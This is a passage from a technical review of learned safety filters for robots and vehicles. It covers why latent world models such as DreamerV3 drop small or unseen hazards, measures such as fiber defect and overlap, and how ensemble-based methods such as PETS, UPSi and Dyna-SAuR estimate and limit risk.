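Unlike this simple autoencoder, an RSSM computes its prior from memory. Encoding a patch that stays in view therefore adds 0.69 nats to the KL when the patch first appears and almost nothing afterwards, while it reduces the reconstruction loss by 0.24 nats in every frame. After three frames, the total reduction exceeds the added KL. In DreamerV3, the low weight on the encoder's share of the KL and the 1-nat threshold also reduce the penalty for encoding the patch to 0.07 nats or less, so by this arithmetic DreamerV3 should keep it. Hafner and colleagues chose these settings partly because some games depend on individual pixels, which a strong KL penalty would erase.

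### Small objects in trained models

In practice, reconstructions still leave out small objects. *Dreaming* (2020) found that the first Dreamer often failed to reconstruct small or thin objects in their correct positions, and called the problem "object vanishing". It attributes the problem to how little such objects contribute to the pixel error, which agrees with the calculation above. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar failure in the video game *Hollow Knight*, where the world model STORM reproduced the scenery accurately but not the player's character or the enemy it was fighting.

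Later tests on Pong contradict Zhang and colleagues' view that Atari games are simple enough for DreamerV3 and STORM to model almost perfectly. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five agents with world models, froze the models, and let an unrelated policy play inside them. In DreamerV3's model, the ball disappeared during play. They then trained a new policy entirely inside each frozen model and tested it in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21. The policy trained in DreamerV3's frozen model scored −20.9, compared with −5.5 for the original DreamerV3 agent. An agent can apparently learn to play from a model that is wrong in important ways, as long as new experience keeps correcting it. A safety filter can tolerate fewer such errors, because missing one object can mean a crash.

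Lu and colleagues also added the average squared error over the ball's pixels to the training loss. In a stricter test, where the policy learned from the generated images, this raised DreamerV3's score from −19.2 to −13.4. The ball stayed visible in the example they show, but the score remained far from 21. Poor reconstruction of the ball was therefore only part of the problem, and the disappearing ball may also reflect errors in the dynamics.

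For the 4 by 4 patch, tripling the weight on its pixels would raise the saving to 0.72 nats, just enough to make the patch worth encoding. But this requires knowing in advance which pixels to weight. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) weights the pixels that influence the controller's actions, which would not help with a hazard that the controller ignores.

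### An accurate model can still miss the danger

Prediction error in the latent state does not measure what the encoder has left out. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves this with a system of two quantities, x₁ and x₂, where the encoder keeps only x₁. In a simple version, the system is safe while 1 − x₁ − x₂ is at least zero, and x₂ doubles every second. For the car, x₂ could be the temperature of an overheating part that no sensor measures.

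Suppose x₁ stays at 0 in two runs. In the first, x₂ also stays at 0, so the system is always safe. In the second, x₂ starts at 0.01 and reaches 1.28 after seven seconds, which is unsafe. The latent state is 0 throughout both runs, and the model predicts it perfectly, so no monitor that receives only latent states and actions can tell the two runs apart.

Much of what an encoder discards is harmless. The colour of the wall has no effect on safety. A hidden quantity that settles down by itself requires only a wider margin, and one that affects the visible motion can be inferred from it. Mootz and colleagues express the remaining risk as a bound on the true safety margin h:

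h ≥ −(Lγ/α + D).

Here γ is the largest error in the latent dynamics, L is the steepest slope of the latent barrier function, and α limits how fast that function may fall. D, the *fiber defect*, is the most that true safety can drop between a reference state and any other reachable state with the same latent state. The bound also requires that the barrier function not overstate safety at the reference states. If Lγ/α is 0.04 and D is 0.3, the total is 0.34, and better dynamics can remove at most 0.04 of it. In tests on a simulated cart that balances a pole, the fiber defect, but not the model error, indicated which encoders gave a useful bound.

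### States that share a latent state get the same verdict

Calculating the fiber defect requires the true state, which a robot's recordings rarely contain. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) presents a measure that needs only recorded actions labeled safe or unsafe. It is based on the fact that a filter that uses only the latent state and the proposed action must classify two situations the same way if they share both. If one situation is safe and the other is unsafe, the filter misclassifies one of them.

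Two recorded images almost never produce exactly the same latent state, so the method groups similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions that fall in a cell with at least one unsafe action. Suppose that 100 safe and 15 unsafe actions fall into three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 35 | 1 |
| C | 25 | 14 |

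Cells B and C contain 60 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 60%. A filter that gives one verdict per cell and accepts none of the recorded unsafe actions has to refuse at least this share of the safe ones. The proof takes three steps:

1. The filter must refuse every cell that contains an unsafe action, here B and C.
2. It thereby refuses all the safe actions in those cells, which are exactly the ones that the overlap counts.
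3. Refusing those cells and no others is enough, so the filter can reach this minimum but cannot go below it.

The overlap is sensitive to single examples. Accepting cell B would cut the refusals from 60% to 25% and let through only one of the 15 unsafe actions. The overlap also depends on cell size, because very small cells would each hold one action and give an overlap of zero. The measure is therefore useful for comparing latent states at a similar resolution. A trained classifier may do better than the minimum because it can classify actions in the same cell differently.

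### Three places to use safety labels

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian used the overlap to compare three ways of building a filter. In the first, the world model trains without safety labels, and a classifier then learns from its latent state. In the second, the world model also trains on the labels, as in latent shielding and SafeDreamer. In the third, a separate encoder learns from the labels alone. The filter uses this encoder's output, while the planner still uses the world model.

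In the test, a planner steers a ball to a goal in a simulated maze. A block sits at a random place in the maze, and only the images show where. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. An action counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or the braking that follows. Conformal calibration set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. The test also included 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same action is safe in one scene and unsafe in the other.

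| Result | Classifier on a finished world model | Labels also train the world model | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, among those due to the block | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Goals reached by the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |
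| Planner runs ending at a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Planner runs ending at the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The images showed the block, but the world model's latent state did not retain it. The model's filter therefore treated both scenes in every pair the same way, rejecting the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. It still met the 2% target because that target is an average over all unsafe actions, most of which involved walls. For unsafe actions involving the block, the error rate was about eight times as high.

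The planner reached as many goals with the separate encoder as with no filter. Without a filter, 37% of runs ended at a wall and 11% at the block. More runs ended in a collision with the separate encoder than with either of the other filters. Those filters prevented later collisions by stopping the ball, but they stopped it short of the goal in more than 60% of the runs where a goal was reachable.

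The classifier must also be able to use the information that the latent state keeps. The same small classifier refused 26% of safe actions when it received the true positions of the ball and the block, and 16% when it used the separate encoder. That encoder's advantage shrinks when the designer tolerates more errors. At an error target of 20%, all three filters refused about 4% of safe actions.

It is less clear why adding the labels to the world model's training helped so little. In the patch example, a violation predictor that depended on the patch would add up to 0.69 nats to the saving, more than enough to keep the patch in the latent state. But the maze model has no decoder or KL term, and learns by predicting its next latent state and working out which action connects two states. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian trained the second design only once, with a single weight on the labels, so the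 result does not rule out joint training for an RSSM.

### Dangers that the camera does not show

A second encoder can recover information the first one dropped, but not information the sensors never recorded. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, studied this problem using heat, which shows up well on an infrared camera but badly on an ordinary one. They trained latent safety filters on an RSSM with and without infrared images.

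In a simulation, a vehicle drives over a hot plate and must not overheat. The ordinary camera shows the burn only after the vehicle has left the plate. When infrared images were added, the fallback policy learned to accelerate off the plate. With the ordinary camera alone, leaving the plate led to a burnt vehicle in the model's predictions, so the policy learned to stay on the plate and the vehicle overheated.

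In the second test, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the safe response was to lift the pan. The filter with only the ordinary camera did so in 15% of 20 trials. When predicting 16 steps ahead without new images, the camera-only model and the model with infrared each missed about a fifth of the unsafe states. But the camera-only model gave more false alarms, labelling 16% of the safe states unsafe, compared with less than 1% for the model with infrared. In one example, the camera-only model predicted that lifting the pan would overheat the wax. These false alarms were more harmful than usual because they discouraged the one action that would have prevented the accident.

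Kim and colleagues propose a test that can reveal such a gap before training a filter. They estimate the *mutual information* between an image and the safety label, which is how much seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the label. On the robot, the ordinary image removed about 22% of the uncertainty and the infrared image about 80%. Balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe states equal weight, showed a much smaller difference, 87% against 97%. The final evaluation for the robot estimate used only four recordings, and the estimate is based on single images, so it excludes what a model could learn from a sequence.

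Sequences of images helped. In a third version, the encoder received only ordinary images, but the decoder had to reconstruct the infrared images too. A single ordinary image contained no more information than before, yet this filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Its model had apparently learned how heat builds up and how lifting the pan affects it. The filter still could not detect exactly when the wax was about to overheat, and it often intervened earlier than necessary. An engineer can therefore use an expensive sensor in training and leave it off the final robot, though the robot will be somewhat more cautious.

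### Remembering what is out of view

The wax filter worked because its latent state carried information forward from earlier images. Formally, the memory h and the random part z should make the rest of the history redundant:

P(future | h_t, z_t, planned actions) = P(future | all past images and actions, planned actions).

An RSSM only approximates this, and Becker and Neumann tested how well it works when images are incomplete. In one set of simulated control tasks, moving walls covered large parts of the picture, and in another, the agent received only every fourth to eighth image. In both settings, RSSM agents earned clearly less reward than agents using the VRKN, a model Becker and Neumann designed to track uncertainty better. In a task where a cup has to catch a ball, the RSSM failed to reconstruct the ball's position even though part of the ball was visible in most of the images.

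These tests measured reward, not violations, but the same weakness would matter for a car that loses sight of a pedestrian behind a van, because a rollout can include the pedestrian only if the latent state still does.

Some accidents would remain unpredictable even if the latent state retained everything the agent had observed. According to *Latent Safety Filters*, Kim and colleagues distinguish an *estimation gap*, where the current image does not reveal the danger, from a *prediction gap*, where a failure is visible once it happens but has no warning signs beforehand. A sudden tyre burst is an example of a prediction gap. The best a model can do is assign the burst the right probability, which requires it to represent randomness correctly.

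### Beliefs that cannot be revised

Becker and Neumann trace the RSSM's overestimate of aleatoric uncertainty to the way it learns. When a new image arrives, the RSSM updates its estimate of the current state but never corrects its estimate of the previous state.

They illustrate the consequence with a story. A person holding a box says there is a hamster inside, and an observer believes it. The box opens and a cat jumps out. Most observers would conclude that the person had lied. An observer who cannot revise past beliefs must keep believing that the box originally held a hamster, and therefore learns that hamsters can turn into cats. Similarly, an RSSM has to attribute every surprise to the latest transition, even when the mistake was in its earlier estimate.

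To measure the effect, Becker and Neumann generated 1,000 sequences of 50 steps from a simple linear system with a state of four numbers. Each step added random noise with variance 0.01, and each observation added noise with variance 0.025. They gave the models the true observation noise and let them learn how the state changes. Under the RSSM's assumptions, the learned step variance was much larger than 0.01. A method that used *smoothing*, which corrects earlier estimates using later observations, recovered the true value, and its learned dynamics were about ten times closer to the true ones.

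The smoothing method worked equally well with an exact formula and with a neural network, so the effect appears to come from the ban on revising estimates of earlier states rather than from the use of a network. The test omitted the RSSM's deterministic memory, so the effect may differ in size in Dreamer.

Becker and Neumann argue that the extra randomness is also one reason RSSMs work so well. A model that gives unlikely events more probability is less likely to be confidently wrong in situations that were rare in its training data. In their view, the added noise partly replaces the estimate of epistemic uncertainty that other methods use. As evidence, they report that an RSSM with smoothing earned less reward on standard tasks, and that the VRKN, which uses smoothing, matched the ordinary RSSM only when it also had an explicit estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

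This evidence is indirect. The smoothing RSSM needed an additional network, which Becker and Neumann consider a poor design, and adding epistemic uncertainty to it did not restore its performance. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not separate the loss of helpful noise from the effect of a worse architecture.

### What extra randomness does to estimates of danger

A model bias that helps an agent earn reward may not help it estimate risk. Suppose the car stops 2 metres short of the wall on average, and its stopping point varies normally with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The chance of a collision is then 2.3%. A model that doubles the standard deviation estimates 16%, enough to trigger a filter with a 15% threshold. If the average stopping point is 2 metres beyond the wall, the same error lowers the estimate from 97.7% to 84%. Overestimating the noise therefore pulls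 risk estimates towards 50%. Filters usually have thresholds far below that, so the error typically causes extra false alarms.

The hamster problem can also hide danger. If the model encodes a shadow as a pedestrian and the next image shows an empty road, training teaches it that pedestrians sometimes vanish. In a later rollout, a real pedestrian might vanish too, making a dangerous plan look safe. Encoding a pedestrian as a shadow would instead teach the model that pedestrians appear from nowhere. Overestimated randomness therefore does not guarantee caution, though nobody seems to have measured how often either mistake happens in a safety filter.

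The noise also does not increase specifically where the model lacks data, so a filter that relies on it for protection may be too cautious on a familiar stretch of track and not cautious enough on an unfamiliar one. Conformal calibration can move the threshold to correct for estimates that are too high overall, but it cannot correct the ranking if the model rates a safe action as riskier than a dangerous one.

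### Failures in the data

Research datasets often contain far more failures than a real system could tolerate. In the maze study, the ball took random actions and 16.8% of them were unsafe, or roughly 16,000 of the 96,000 actions used for training. Kim and colleagues deliberately included unsafe behaviour in their 180 recordings of the wax pan. If a type of failure occurred by chance in one recording in a thousand, 180 recordings would have an 84% chance of containing none.

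A world model can sometimes predict a failure after training only on recordings of the events that lead to it. For example, a model trained on skids on an open track can predict a skid into a wall if the designer has marked the wall's position. A learned violation predictor, however, still needs examples of crashes.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy write in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that covering every safety-critical situation in training is extremely difficult. They warn that a latent safety filter may miss new hazards, fail to prevent known ones, and confidently classify risky unfamiliar situations as safe. This is partly because an imagined rollout can drift from an unfamiliar latent state towards familiar ones.

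### Labels that miss the danger

A good latent state and many examples of failure are of little use if the labels are wrong. Labels often rely on a stand-in for the real danger. Kim and colleagues, for example, labelled a state unsafe when the wax's average brightness in the infrared image exceeded 0.75. They equate this with about 77°C, although they give the camera's range as 57 to 72°C. The filter learned to keep the brightness below the limit, so it protects the wax only as far as brightness tracks temperature.

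The maze study had a different mismatch, because its encoders and classifiers were trained on earlier labels that counted contacts during braking but not during the action before it. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian corrected the labels before calibrating and testing the filters. This kept the 2% target meaningful, since the target applies to whatever is labelled unsafe in the calibration data.

Without such a correction, calibration can make the filter look safer than it is. Suppose the labels miss one type of accident that accounts for 20% of all unsafe actions, and the filter has learned to accept every action that leads to it. Calibration on the remaining 80% can hold the error rate there at 2%. The filter would then accept 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 100%, or 21.6%, of all unsafe actions, while the error rate measured with the same labels would still be 2%.

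## How does an ensemble of learned models predict danger?

A car that measures its position and speed directly needs no encoder, and the designer can mark the wall as a range of positions. The main remaining risk is that the dynamics model predicts the wrong position. A *probabilistic ensemble* estimates this risk by training several networks on the same task and comparing their predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) uses such an ensemble in a planning agent called PETS, and many safety methods build on this version.

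### What each member learns

Each network, or *member*, receives the current state and an action. For every number in the next state it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which define a normal distribution. For a single number, training minimises the average of

(μ − s′)² / σ² + ln σ²,

where s′ is the value that actually followed. The first term penalises errors, more heavily when σ is small. The second term stops the network from escaping that penalty with a huge σ. If a member is typically wrong by 0.2 metres, the loss is lowest at σ = 0.2, where it is −2.22. It rises to −0.61 if the member outputs 0.1 and to −1.58 if it outputs 0.4, so halving the correct σ costs more than doubling it.

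σ thus reflects how much outcomes vary in the recorded data, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The loss does not constrain σ far from the data, and Chua and colleagues warn that it takes arbitrary values there. A single network therefore can't reliably indicate that a situation is unfamiliar.

Comparing members only helps if they differ. Chua and colleagues gave each of their five members its own dataset, made by drawing N examples with replacement from the N recorded ones. Each dataset repeats some examples and leaves out about 37% of the recorded ones. If the car's records contain a single skid, each member has a 63% chance of training on it, so there is about an 89% chance that some of the five trained on it and others did not. Their predictions for similar stops will then probably differ.

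Thomas and colleagues instead train every member on all the data. Their members differ only because each starts from its own random weights and receives the examples in a different order. If the records contain no skids, neither approach ensures that the members disagree about them.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose five members predict how far the car will be from a hazard after an action. Their means are 0.2, 0.8, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.6 metres, and each has a standard deviation of 0.2. The average prediction is 1.0 metre. The variance splits into two parts:

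total variance = mean of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

0.28 = 0.04 + 0.24.

The 0.04 is aleatoric. The 0.24, the disagreement, is epistemic and makes up about 86% of the total.

Averaging the members' predictions hides the risk that the first member predicts. A single network that predicted 1.0 metre with a standard deviation of 0.2 would put contact five standard deviations away, a chance of about one in 3.5 million. The first member puts it only one standard deviation away, a chance of 16%. The other four give it almost no chance, so the ensemble's average probability is about 3%. A filter with a 15% threshold would accept the action if it used that average and reject it if it checked each member separately. The predictions alone aren't enough to determine whether the first member is right or is the least accurate of the five.

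### Sampling futures from different members

To look several steps ahead, PETS samples 20 futures for each plan. At every step, it draws the next state from one ensemble member's distribution. Chua and colleagues tried two versions. One picks a new member at random at each step, and the other keeps the same member for the whole future.

Predictions of danger can differ greatly depending on whether each simulated future keeps the same ensemble member or changes member at every step. Suppose the five members misjudge the distance covered per action by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 centimetres. If each future keeps its member, these errors add up, and after 15 actions the futures have a standard deviation of 21 centimetres. If the member changes at every step, the errors partly cancel and the standard deviation is only 5.5 centimetres. Keeping the member represents the uncertainty better, because the real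 car's brakes do not change from one step to the next. It also lets the agent separate the variance within each member's futures from the variance between members, even over many steps.

Twenty futures are too few to reliably detect a rare accident. In the example above, if each member generated four futures, there would be about a 50% chance that none of the 20 touched the hazard.

PETS chooses actions by expected reward and has no separate safety check. On a simulated running robot, it matched the reward of leading model-free methods with 8 times less data than one and 125 times less than another. On all but the simplest of four tasks, probabilistic ensembles earned more reward than single probabilistic networks or ensembles whose members output no σ. The sampling method made little difference to reward. But average reward hardly changes when one run in a thousand ends in an accident, so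 these results don't show which sampling method is safer.

### Penalising imagined violations

Thomas and colleagues trained a policy on futures sampled from an ensemble and penalised every imagined violation. Their proof that a large enough penalty makes the best policy safe also gives the size of the penalty. Suppose rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and a crash follows within H steps once it has become inevitable. An agent heading for a crash earns at most r_max per step for H steps, then −C per step forever. An agent that stays safe earns at least r_min per step forever. Staying safe is always better if

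C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and H = 15, C must exceed 0.16 per step, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 16 points at the moment of the crash. If a crash could take 100 steps, the single penalty would need to be about 173 points, because discounting shrinks a later penalty more.

To extend the proof to a learned model, Thomas and colleagues replace the predicted next state with a set of possible next states and plan for the worst one. The policy then chooses a safe action if the set always contains the true next state and at least one action has a worst-case value of r_min/(1 − γ) or more. The ensemble members' predictions could supply such a set. In the experiments, however, planning for the worst case seemed too cautious and hindered exploration, so Thomas and colleagues averaged over the members instead. The proof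 doesn't cover averaging, which reduces a 16-point penalty to about half a point when the chance of contact is 3%.

Thomas and colleagues tested their method, SMBPO, on four simulated robots. Three must not fall over, and the fourth must not touch the ground with its head. Over five runs per task, SMBPO earned similar or higher rewards than four model-free safety methods, with far fewer violations. The paper plots the violations but doesn't list totals. SMBPO also had fewer violations than MBPO, which is the same algorithm without the penalty. Since MBPO uses the same ensemble, this comparison shows the value of the penalty but gives little evidence about the value of disagreement among the models.

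### Planning for the worst prediction

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, kept the worst case but applied it only to safety. Their planner averages the predicted reward over the members and takes the cost from whichever member predicts the most danger:

cost of a plan = Σ βᵗ × max over members of c(predicted state after step t).

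Here c is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and β is a discount factor. The search resembles SafeDreamer's online planner, which ranks safe plans by reward and, when too few are safe, chooses those with the lowest cost. The ensemble planner runs 500 sequences of eight actions through every member, discards those with a predicted violation, and refits its sampling distribution to the best 12. It repeats this for up to eight rounds.

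Liu and colleagues set β to 0.4, so a violation at the eighth step counts less than 0.2% as much as one at the first. When every sequence contains a violation, the planner therefore strongly favors one in which it happens late.

Each member in this method predicts a single next state, without a σ. In the five-member example, the planner would treat even the prediction of 0.2 metres as safe and accept the action, unless the marked hazard included a margin of at least that distance. Using the worst member's prediction accounts for disagreement between members, but not for the randomness that each member would predict if it output a σ.

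The tests used two simulated robots in Safety Gym, each with an easier and a harder navigation task. The table gives the violations in the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Robust planner | Penalty, same search | Penalty, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point robot, harder | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car robot, easier | 7 | 104 | 139 |
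| Car robot, harder | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The two alternative planners subtract a penalty for violations from the reward instead of discarding dangerous plans. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to planning near hazards, where most of the highest-scoring plans may be unsafe. A search that averages all of these plans moves towards the unsafe ones, whereas their planner removes the unsafe plans first. All three planners use the same ensemble, so the table does not show how much the ensemble contributes. A comparison with a planner that uses a single model would have tested this.

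This method's classifier of unsafe states must learn from recorded violations, as the violation predictors in latent world models do. But the method learns quickly. On the easier Point task, it needed about 10,000 steps, half of them random, while a model-free method with an adaptive penalty needed 4 million. Liu and colleagues call this a 40-fold saving, but 4 million is 400 times 10,000.

### Shortening rollouts when members disagree

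An agent can also use the model only where its members agree. Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, measure disagreement as the average KL divergence between the members' predicted distributions, taken over all pairs. For two normal distributions with the same σ, the divergence is

(μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2σ².

The five predictions in the example have an average divergence of 7.5 nats. If each member had a standard deviation of 1 metre instead of 0.2, the same five means would give only 0.3 nats, because a disagreement over half a metre matters less when stops vary by a metre.

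The algorithm limits the average disagreement in the data that train the policy. It adapts the length of its rollouts to the disagreement and mixes real experience into the imagined data. Zanger and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a policy update can raise the expected cost. The bound tightens as the model becomes more accurate and the update smaller. It depends on the model's largest error over all states, which is intractable to compute, so the algorithm limits average errors instead. On simulated walking robots, the algorithm matched the performance of model-free methods with 10 to 20 times less data. It kept to its cost limits about as well as they did, so its safety advantage comes mainly from needing fewer real steps.

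A shortened rollout, like latent shielding's short look-ahead, can also end before an accident that is already unavoidable. During training, a value estimate can account for what happens after the rollout ends. A safety check, however, should treat the uncertainty itself as a reason to reject the action, as two methods from 2026 do.

### Certifying a way out

One of these methods is a *predictive safety filter*, which looks for a complete escape plan before each action. It solves the problem

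minimise ‖a − u₀‖², subject to every predicted state being safe and the last one lying in the terminal set,

where a is the proposed action and u₀ is the first action of the plan. The *terminal set* is a region in which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the car, it could contain all states in which the car stands still short of the wall. If a safe plan can begin with the proposed action, the filter leaves the action alone. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change that allows one.

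Because the outcome of a plan is uncertain, the filter surrounds the plan with a *tube*, a set of states at each step that should include every possible outcome. The plan passes only if the whole tube is safe. If the car is due to stop 2 metres before the wall, the plan passes with a tube that extends 1.5 metres in each direction and fails with one that extends 2.5 metres.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, Gronauer and colleagues (2024) built XMPSC, a filter of this kind that uses a probabilistic ensemble. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) object in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* that XMPSC has no mechanism to keep its plans out of regions where the ensemble is unreliable. A plan through such a region may look safe only because the model is wrong, and its tube may not contain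 the states that actually occur.

Their own filter, UPSi, adds a certainty requirement. For a single number, it computes

G = aleatoric variance / (aleatoric variance + epistemic variance).

The average of G over the state's dimensions must stay above a threshold at every step of the plan. In the five-member example, G is 0.04/0.28, or 0.14. The tests used thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, so UPSi would search for another action even though the average prediction is a metre away from the hazard. With a threshold of 0.9 and a σ of 0.2 metres, the standard deviation of the members' means could be at most about 7 centimetres.

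Disagreement determines where UPSi may plan, while aleatoric uncertainty determines how wide the tube is. In a simplified form, the variance behind the tube grows as

next variance = F² × current variance + σ²,

where F is how strongly a deviation at one step carries over to the next. If F is 1 and σ is 0.2 metres, the standard deviation grows from 0.2 metres after one step to 0.63 after ten.

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that a more careful version of this tube contains every state the system could reach. The proof assumes that, wherever the certainty requirement holds, the ensemble's members don't underestimate the noise and have negligible bias. It also requires smooth dynamics with known limits. In a test on a simulated cart that balances a pole, the tube contained all 100,000 simulated runs, given a well-trained model and the true noise limits.

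The test of the complete filter used the simplified tube and gave up the formal guarantee. It covered a pendulum, the cart and pole, and a drone whose state has 12 numbers, with eight training runs per method. UPSi earned about as much reward as XMPSC and two unfiltered methods, MBPO and the model-free soft actor-critic. It had fewer violations during training than XMPSC, especially on the cart and the drone. Frauenknecht and colleagues show the violations only as curves, but they do list how often each filter failed to find a plan during training:

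| Task | UPSi: no plan found | XMPSC: no plan found | UPSi: computing time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 11 (0.04% of steps) | 142 (0.56%) | 0.04–0.10 s |
| Cart and pole | 382 (0.75%) | 3,660 (7.15%) | 0.27–1.68 s |
| Drone | 430 (0.42%) | 664 (0.65%) | 10.0–25.8 s |

These failures leave the agent less protected, though they are not violations themselves. UPSi first follows the rest of its last valid plan. If that runs out, it lets the policy's action through unchecked.

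The drone result has further limits. The tube covered only 40% of the probability in the model's predicted distribution, although Frauenknecht and colleagues give 99% as an example of a suitable level. After training, the filter changed between 81% and 100% of the drone's actions, though many of the changes may have been tiny. Computing each action also takes at least 10 seconds, so the method can't yet be used on a flying drone.

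### Training a filter inside the ensemble

UPSi does its expensive search before every action. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a neural network in advance to act as the filter. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, repeats three steps:

1. An ensemble of seven members trains on all the real data collected so far.
2. The filter trains on imagined rollouts. Entering an unsafe state counts as a failure, and so does leaving the region where the ensemble is sufficiently certain.
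3. The policy trains on real and imagined experience while the filter corrects its actions. This produces 40,000 new real steps.

The new data enlarge the region of certainty, so the next filter can allow more.

For each state, the filter outputs a boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, and replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. Suppose the car's actions run from −1 for full braking to 1 for full acceleration. The sign of the filter's output determines which side of the boundary is forbidden, and the size determines how much of the range is forbidden. An output of −0.75 forbids everything above −0.5, so the car has to brake at half strength or more. An output of −0.25 forbids only actions above 0.5, so the car can't accelerate at more than half strength. A small penalty on the size of the output discourages the filter from blocking more than necessary.

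The filter earns 1 point for each step without a failure and loses 1/(1 − γ) points when one occurs. If a failure comes after T steps, its total discounted return is

(1 − 2γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

With γ at 0.99, this is −100 for an immediate failure, −72 for a failure after 15 steps and about 0 for a failure after 69. The filter's value estimate therefore gives a lower bound on the expected time to failure. If the estimate is accurate and equals zero, the expected time is at least 69 steps, though individual runs may fail much sooner.

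Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten runs each. In the first, a cart has to move close to the end of its track without leaving it or letting its pole tilt more than 24 degrees. In the second, a two-legged robot called Walker has to move forward while keeping its height and tilt within limits. They compared it with methods including PPO-Lagrangian, a model-free method with an adaptive penalty; DH-RL, which learns a similar filter by direct trial and error; and Infoprop-Dyna, which trains on an ensemble without any safety mechanism.

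Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per run on the cart task, and on both tasks it had at least 100 times fewer failures than every other method. Of the three safety methods, it earned the most reward on the cart task and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian on Walker. Infoprop-Dyna earned more reward than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks.

Eisele and colleagues also removed parts of the filter's design one at a time, but they did not remove the certainty requirement, so its contribution to the low failure counts is unclear. They did check whether the ensemble was accurate where its uncertainty was low. For five successive models from one run of the cart task, they compared predictions with the true next states on two slices of the state space. In this small test, every state-action pair classed as certain had a prediction error below 0.01, and the accurate region was considerably larger than the certain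 one.

The failure counts exclude any failures during initial data collection, which took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for Walker. Eisele and colleagues collected this data without safety constraints. They used controllers that kept the robot balanced, but replaced every second action with a random one. PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL had the same number of uncounted steps, so the comparison with them is fair. On a real robot, though, any falls during those 4 million steps would count as failures.

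### Where these methods can fail

Walker needed so much initial data because its filter has to evaluate large parts of a six-dimensional action space in every state. UPSi's tests began with far fewer steps, between 8,192 and 65,536, but its theory assumes a controller that already keeps the system safe near its starting point. Such a controller visits few states, so the agent can at first plan only in a small region. Random actions cover more states but cause more accidents.

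Ensembles also depend on their members making different mistakes. Suppose the car has only stopped on dry roads, and its state contains position and speed but nothing about the road surface. On ice, the models receive the same input as on a dry road, so all five may predict that the car will stop a metre short of the wall. Their disagreement is then close to zero and G is close to 1, so none of these methods would detect the danger from disagreement. UPSi's guarantee does not cover this case because it assumes negligible bias.

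The ensembles in the 2026 tests predicted short lists of meaningful numbers, from 2 for the pendulum to 17 for Walker. Liu and colleagues replaced the simulated distance sensors in Safety Gym with the relative coordinates of nearby objects because those were easier to predict. A robot with only a camera has no such list. Its ensemble can train on latent states instead, but every member then depends on what information the encoder has kept.

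## Does adding an ensemble to a latent world model make it safer?

Seo and colleagues trained an RSSM on images of a simulated car that had to avoid a circular area and a rectangular one. The training data contained no drives into the rectangle. When they gave the model actions that steered the car into the rectangle, the predicted images showed the car entering it and then jumping to a safe position. A latent safety filter trained on such rollouts learns that the rectangle is harmless.

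Checking whether each predicted state looks familiar would not catch this error, because the rollout has drifted back to a familiar latent state in which the car's new position looks normal. The transition is anomalous, because no action could have moved the car there. Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, therefore uses an ensemble to judge each combination of latent state and action, and treats strong disagreement as a failure.

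### Measuring disagreement about the next latent state

UNISafe first trains the world model on recordings, then freezes its weights. The frozen encoder converts the recordings into sequences of latent states. Five small networks, or ten for the simulated car, then learn to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each outputs a mean and a variance, as in an ordinary probabilistic ensemble.

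To compare these predictions, UNISafe uses the *Jensen–Rényi divergence*:

u = H(mixture of all members' distributions) − average of H(each member's distribution).

H is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If all members predict the same distribution, the mixture is no wider than each of them, and u is zero. Seo and colleagues chose a form of entropy that has an exact formula for mixtures of normal distributions. For a single number, if every member has the same standard deviation σ, it gives

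u = −ln[average over all pairs of exp(−(μᵢ − μⱼ)² / 4σ²)],

where the pairs include each member with itself.

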